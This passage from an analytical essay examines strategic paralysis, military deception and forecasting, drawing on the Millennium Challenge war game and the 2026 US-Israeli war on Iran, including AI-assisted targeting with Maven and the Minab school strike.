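Popular accounts get several details wrong. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, which compares Red's methods with Iran's dispersed command in 2026, gives the losses as 16 ships, while Zenko and Jones both say 19. It also says Van Riper filed a report twelve days after the exercise and walked out when the command ignored it. He actually gave up command of Red after six days but stayed on as an adviser, and he dated his report 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. Popular accounts are also wrong that the umpires refloated the entire fleet,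 since four losses stood.

Many accounts describe the attack as a victory for low technology. The National Security Archive (2024) referred to "low-tech warfare" when it announced the release of Van Riper's report. The couriers and speedboats fit this description, but a reporter at Kernan's briefing cited Van Riper as saying that cruise missiles caused most of the naval losses.

Nobody learned much from the exercise about whether effects-based planning works. Kernan said the idea was sound but "ain't ready yet". The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of Pentagon advisers, saw substance in the idea but doubted that the exercise had added much to what was known about how to apply it. The panel also struggled to understand what operational net assessment was. It based these views on short presentations from the command, which had every reason to present the results favourably.

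### False data

Van Riper also tried to mislead Blue about Red. He wanted Blue to be unsure whether the country's supreme leader controlled him, and he added terrorists, pirates and a fishing company with aims of their own. He and the diplomat playing the supreme leader hid their intentions from each other, so an intercepted conversation between them could have misled Blue. He used his chemical weapons as "bait" to draw Blue's troops into fights where Red had the better position.

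Cheap deception can ruin an apparently reliable source. Suppose that half of a country's launch sites contain missile batteries. A site with a battery produces radio traffic on 90% of days, and an empty site on 10%. An analyst who hears traffic can then be 90% sure that there is a battery. If the defender puts transmitters that imitate batteries at half of the empty sites, that probability falls to 64%. If the defender puts them at every empty site, it falls to 50%, the same as if the analyst had never listened. Years of further recordings won't help, because the real and false traffic look alike, but a photograph might.

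A modeller that knows about the transmitters loses a source of information but can ignore it and be no worse off than before, while one that hasn't noticed them will keep reporting 90% confidence. Superhuman modelling should therefore help a good deal against deception. An AI could compare radio traffic with photographs, fuel deliveries and soldiers' phone records, so the defender would have to fake them all consistently.

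Deceiving an opponent is difficult but not impossible. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England with false radio traffic, dummy landing craft and reports from double agents. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings. Allied codebreakers could read enough German messages to see that the deception was working. A defender facing a secret AI model might never find out which of its deceptions had affected the model's predictions.

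A defending government can also mislead modellers about how it would behave. If it recognises a small provocation as a test, like those DARPA's COMPASS programme was meant to design, it can react differently from how it would in a real war.

The two-site game shows how such a trap could work. For several weeks before a war, the defender lets the attacker see its battery at each site half the time. An attacker who trusts this pattern will strike the first site and expect to gain 1.5. If the defender keeps the battery at the first site when the war begins, the attacker gains nothing. The attacker could have guaranteed an average of 0.75 by ignoring the pattern and choosing at random, but then its model of the defender would have been useless.

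## The 2026 war on Iran as a test

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 with better intelligence, more accurate weapons and far more computing power than American planners had in 1991 or 2003. They killed Iran's leader on the first day. Nine months later the Islamic Republic still governs the country, and its forces still attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the channel that carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. No earlier war comes as close to testing whether a plan to paralyse a state can work with better machines, though this one tested some parts of such a plan much more thoroughly than others.

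### Aims and opening strikes

On the first day of the war, President Donald Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had finished. *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French research institute Ifri, lists five declared aims: regime change, dismantling Iran's nuclear programme and its ballistic missile forces, destroying its navy, and disrupting its network of allied armed groups abroad. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, write that Israel saw the war as a fight for its existence, while Washington concentrated on Iran's military power and kept changing its objectives. Neither attacker tied its aims to a measurable end state.

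In Ifri's account, the attackers expected to change the regime by killing its leaders. They had become overconfident after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the January 2026 raid in which US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Both operations were quick, but neither depended on a large, hostile state collapsing under bombardment. Mattis had warned in 2008 against generalising in this way.

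The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners had managed more than 150 in the same period of the 1991 war, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. One of the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. The ability to find leaders had improved greatly since 2003, when fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders failed.

Predicting what would follow was harder. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom Just Security describes as at least as hardline as his father, succeeded him. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic and controls most of its missiles, kept their authority and may have gained more. Just Security also argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining began. Iran's government could no longer save him by making concessions, and the strike showed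 the survivors that they were fighting for their lives.

### What Iran could still do

The attackers flew nearly 19,000 sorties in 40 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. *Fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum, 2026), the French text, reports about 24,000 strikes, but Ifri's English summary gives that figure as the number of targets hit. The difference matters a little, because one target may take several strikes.

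The ceasefire did not settle the war. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a deal, which Mojtaba Khamenei said he had approved despite reservations, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026). Within weeks Iran was attacking commercial ships, the United States was striking Iran in return, and Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", according to Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*. The blockade resumed on 14 July, the same day Shuker and Milburn published their verdict that the war had ended on terms written in Tehran.

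Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). In early December, *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) described repeated Iranian attacks on tankers over the previous month and an impasse over Iran's enriched uranium. *Iran War Day 281* (Nicastro, 2026) reported that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were firing missiles at Saudi Arabia. The table compares Ifri's verdicts from May with the situation later in the year.

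| Aim | Ifri's verdict | Position later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the regime | Failed | Mojtaba Khamenei leads a working government |
| Dismantle the nuclear programme | Partial success | Enrichment stopped by July; Iran refuses to give up its highly enriched uranium, about 440 kg in May |
| Dismantle the missile forces | Partial success | By July, missiles down from about 2,500 to between 1,000 and 1,200, and usable launchers from about 480 to 100 |
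| Destroy the navy | Largely achieved | Mines, drones, missiles and small boats still threaten shipping |
| Disrupt the allied armed groups | Failed | Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia in December |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added during the war) | Not achieved | Repeated attacks on tankers in November |

The attackers were more successful at destroying things than at changing how people behaved. For example, suppose that strikes cut the chance of Iran hitting a given tanker in the strait from 5% to 0.5%. That removes nine-tenths of the physical danger. But if the ship and its cargo are worth $200 million, the owner still faces an average loss of $1 million per voyage, and the crew may refuse to sail. The strait stays closed until owners, crews and insurers change their minds. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* reports that insurance for the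 passage effectively collapsed, stranding hundreds of ships in the Gulf.

The attackers also had to predict how friendly states would act. Trump planned to have warships escort tankers through the strait, but Saudi Arabia refused to let US forces use its bases and airspace, and the plan collapsed within days.

### Mosaic defence

Iran had prepared for an attack on its leaders for two decades. Under a system it calls mosaic defence, local commanders receive their authority in advance so that they can keep fighting without orders from the capital. Shuker and Milburn trace the system to 2005, when Mohammad Ali Jafari and Hassan Abbasi formalised it at the Revolutionary Guards' strategy centre. As the 2026 campaign began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that his country had had "two decades to study defeats of the U.S. military" in neighbouring countries.

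Simple arithmetic explains the appeal of letting regional commands act alone. Suppose a force has 30 commands that act only on orders from one headquarters. An attacker with a 90% chance of silencing the headquarters has a 90% chance of stopping them all. If each command can act alone, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of silencing each one, three will survive on average. The chance of silencing all 30 is only about 4%, because the attacker needs a long series of successes, much as Churchill did at the Dardanelles.

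With authority dispersed, a commander who has standing permission to fire may do so when the government would prefer quiet, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether an attack on a ship reflects government policy. Dispersal also makes detailed modelling harder. A detailed model of Khamenei's mind would have lost much of its value on the first day of the war, and modelling dozens of local commanders would require far more information. However, predicting only whether some of them will keep firing is fairly easy.

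The system had a partial test in June 2025. In the first hours of a twelve-day war, Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and several other commanders. Khamenei appointed successors the same day, and Iran fired its first large missile salvo that night. Israel killed one of the new appointees within days, but Iran kept firing until the ceasefire. The command structure survived, but it still relied on Khamenei to choose replacements.

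Iran seems to have addressed this weakness. The New York Times reported during the 2025 war that Khamenei had picked replacements down the chain of command and named three clerics as possible successors to himself. In August 2025 Iran also created a Defence Council to coordinate its defence plans. It is less clear how far Iran widened the powers of local commanders before 2026.

Iran responded quickly in 2026 even though Khamenei was dead. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, listed reports of Iranian attacks in seven countries on the first day. Ifri credits mosaic defence with absorbing the initial shock and letting Iran rebuild its command rapidly. The attackers then moved from trying to paralyse Iran to attrition, and finally to coercion, which their original plan had excluded. Still, the doctrine's effect is hard to separate from that of Iran's other advantages. The country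 is about four times the size of Iraq, and under almost any system a state with many experienced officers can replace those who are killed.

Supporters of the in-principle view see this as close to what Mattis described. The attackers found and hit their targets with rare precision, but the enemy adapted and the strikes did not produce the intended political effect. Friction also persisted. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait on the second day. In December an F-16 crashed near the strait because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

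But for this view to be right, Iran's response must have been impossible for anyone to foresee, not just missed by these attackers. That is harder to defend, because the response followed a doctrine Iran had adopted 21 years earlier. The strikes were also imperfect. Some launchers survived, and the attackers never established what had happened to much of the enriched uranium.

### What Maven was for

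The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help staffs find targets and direct attacks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped the attackers reach 1,000 targets within a day and 13,000 within a month. ICT's *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber*, an Israeli study, describes the use of AI in the campaign to develop targets, support cyber operations and coordinate forces.

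None of these uses involves forecasting how Iranian society would react. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success.

Supporters of the knowledge view can therefore say that the war did not test superhuman modelling, because AI improved the physical predictions while people made the behavioural ones in the usual way. The public record seems to support this, although either government may have used other models in secret. If so, the war also gives the knowledge view little support. A model of Iran's clerics, officers and shopkeepers might have shown the attackers that they were too optimistic, or its predictions might have been as optimistic as theirs.

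The division of labour may even have done harm. Staff can count each evening how many targets they have struck, so their attention may drift from effects to numbers. According to Just Security, the campaign drifted in this way, from target sets chosen for identifiable effects towards wearing down Iranian forces in general. An AI that greatly speeds up the easily counted part of the work could strengthen that tendency.

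### The school in Minab

The worst known error of the first day was a strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed 123 schoolchildren, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes the basic problem as an outdated record. The site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's file on it. If so, the failure was in the data about a building and did not involve predicting how people would behave.

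The dispute is over why nobody caught the mistake. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK lists three causes from an unreleased Pentagon review: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, has no doubt that AI helped with targeting but believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot say how much blame belongs to the outdated intelligence, the software or the people who approved the strike.

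These explanations are compatible, and speed worsens the problem each one describes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staffs chose many of the targets beforehand, so they had longer to check those, but the number of errors still grows with the number of targets. If one file in a thousand is dangerously out of date, a list of 24,000 targets contains about 24 such files.

The Minab strike fits the knowledge view quite well, because better data would probably have prevented it. An AI that compared every file with recent photographs might have detected the school. But a faster system working from the same outdated files would only make the same mistakes sooner, and correcting the files would not have helped anyone predict whether Iran's government would fall.

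### What forecasters expected

Some analysts predicted the main outcome on the day the war began. In the Stimson Center's first-day commentary, Grieco, Preble and colleagues (2026), in *Experts React*, Kelly Grieco wrote that Iran was likely to emerge "battered but not broken". Grieco gave three main reasons:

- **The record.** Air power had never toppled a government by itself. In Libya in 2011, organised rebels on the ground had exploited NATO's bombing, and Iran had no comparable force.
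- **The stakes.** A study of thirty conflicts between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003 found that coercion failed most often when American demands threatened the other state's survival.
- **The public.** People under bombardment tend to close ranks against the attacker, even when they fear and despise their own leaders.

This is the best evidence from the war for the other-obstacle view. Grieco correctly answered the question that mattered most to the plan without secret data or an elaborate model. A good forecast was available to anyone who wanted it, as it was with the Sigma games of 1964.

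The forecast was also fairly easy to make. Anyone who knew only that bombing alone had never brought down a government would have predicted the same. "Battered but not broken" covers everything from a crippled state to one that comes out stronger, so it could hardly be wrong unless the government fell. Grieco may also have been right partly for the wrong reason. Iranians did not rise up, but they may have stayed at home out of fear rather than solidarity. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) notes that the security forces had brutally crushed nationwide protests shortly before the war.

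More specific questions were harder to answer. In the same Stimson commentary, Emma Ashford warned that the war might disrupt oil supplies, but noted that scholars disagreed about whether Iran could close the strait. Ashford thought the effect on prices could be minor if the war stayed limited, or severe if it spread. Oil cost about $70 a barrel before the war, and a month after the ceasefire it cost more than $100.

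Parts of the US government had foreseen the danger, but the administration did not act on the forecast. According to Just Security, military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political decision-makers rejected the premise. Shuker and Milburn report that two officials familiar with the early planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, and could probably have kept it open by sending ships there first.

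American intelligence also estimated during the war that Iran could endure the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days. The first blockade lasted 66 days, so it did not test the estimate. By 5 December the second had lasted 144 days without a settlement. That is a good result for a behavioural forecast, though a minimum is much easier to get right than an exact duration.

Endurance was central to Iran's strategy. A Breaking Defense article argues that Iran could bear great destruction because its government was fighting to survive, while Americans had less at stake and tired of rising prices. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections. Grieco co-wrote the Breaking Defense article, so it is not an independent check on the February forecast.

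### Deptula's defence

Deptula, who planned the air attacks of 1991, recognised his own method in the opening strikes. In the Mitchell Institute podcast *Operation Epic Fury*, recorded on 4 March, he said their pattern showed an effects-based approach, aimed at "systemic paralysis" rather than destruction for its own sake. He said that whether it would achieve the political outcome was "another question entirely".

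Setting that aside is surprising, because a plan that works backwards from a political outcome depends on the link between the attacks and that outcome. Deptula's colleague Doug Birkey said on the same podcast that the end state was not very clear. If so, nobody could have worked backwards from it properly, and the campaign was at best half of an effects-based plan. Ifri doubts even that, and traces the campaign to an Israeli preference for eliminating enemies rather than to the classic theories of air power.

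Deptula's defence is stronger if one accepts his version of the aims. He listed three: to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, destroy its missiles, and weaken its ability to project power. Regime change was not among them. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a related argument by Lance Gordon, that the strikes have contained Iran indefinitely without changing its regime, as the United States contained Iraq after 1991. Iran has lost many of its missiles and most of its navy. But a contained country would not normally be able to close one of the world's main oil routes, which was open when the war began.

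In July, Deptula replied in *Altitude is not strategy, over Iran or elsewhere* to the claim that air power had failed at Hormuz. He argued that critics should not blame aircraft alone, because keeping a strait open also takes escorts, minesweepers, ground-based defences and diplomacy. This is fair, but he concedes a good deal by saying it, since the early appeal of strategic paralysis was that aircraft could make most of the rest unnecessary.

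### The rings in reverse

Jacob Stoil, a historian at the US Army War College, thinks the attackers started at the wrong end of Warden's rings. In War Room's *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran*, written during the campaign, he calls the opening attack one of the most effective decapitation strikes in history. It may have caused temporary paralysis but did not bring down the state.

Stoil explains this by distinguishing fragile states from robust ones. In a fragile state, subordinates cannot act without the leader, the security forces have little loyalty and nobody has arranged a succession. Killing the leader of such a state may work as Warden hoped. Iran, however, had loyal security forces in every city and rural district, with long practice in putting down protests. Stoil therefore wanted the attackers to begin with the outermost ring, by which he meant the local police, the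 Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia. If these forces lost the ability or the will to repress people, the public might bring down the regime.

The diagnosis is persuasive, and anyone could have made it before the war from public information. The remedy is more doubtful because it replaces one prediction about a leader's death with several about how other people will act. It works only if local forces lose the will to fight instead of becoming more determined, the public notices, and enough people then risk their lives in the street. Stoil expects bombing to make the state look weak, which would make people readier to join a revolt. Grieco expects it to make them unite behind the state. Both effects could occur in the same city, and nobody had measured which would be larger.

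Attacking local forces would also mean bombing thousands of small posts in the middle of towns, with many more chances of another Minab. Stoil himself describes repression in Iran as organised district by district, which suggests that the outer ring was dispersed in much the same way as the military command.

### How much one war can settle

The war showed that killing a head of state and striking a thousand targets in a day is not always enough to bring down a government. It does not refute Warden's claim, which was only about what normally follows the loss of a strong leader. By the usual statistical standard, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any success rate up to 95%.

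The war is even less help in choosing between the three views, because a supporter of any of them could have predicted the result. Suppose an air campaign without a good model of the society has a 20% chance of toppling the government if the knowledge view is right, and a 10% chance if the in-principle view is right. A reader who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now favour the in-principle view by only 53% to 47%. A success would have moved the same reader much further, to 67% for the knowledge view.

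The result may also change. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judges that the United States is losing even though it has won nearly every engagement, but the war had not ended when Schmitt wrote. Slobodan Milosevic fell from power in October 2000, sixteen months after NATO stopped bombing Serbia. If Iran's government falls in 2027, some people will credit the strikes, others the blockade or the economy, and it will be very hard to show who is right.

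The most useful evidence may still be secret. Before the attack, officials in both governments presumably wrote down how they expected Khamenei's successor, the Revolutionary Guards, the Saudis and the shipping companies to act. If those forecasts included probabilities, historians could one day score them and see whether the planners had predicted badly, had never asked the right questions, or had good answers that their leaders ignored.
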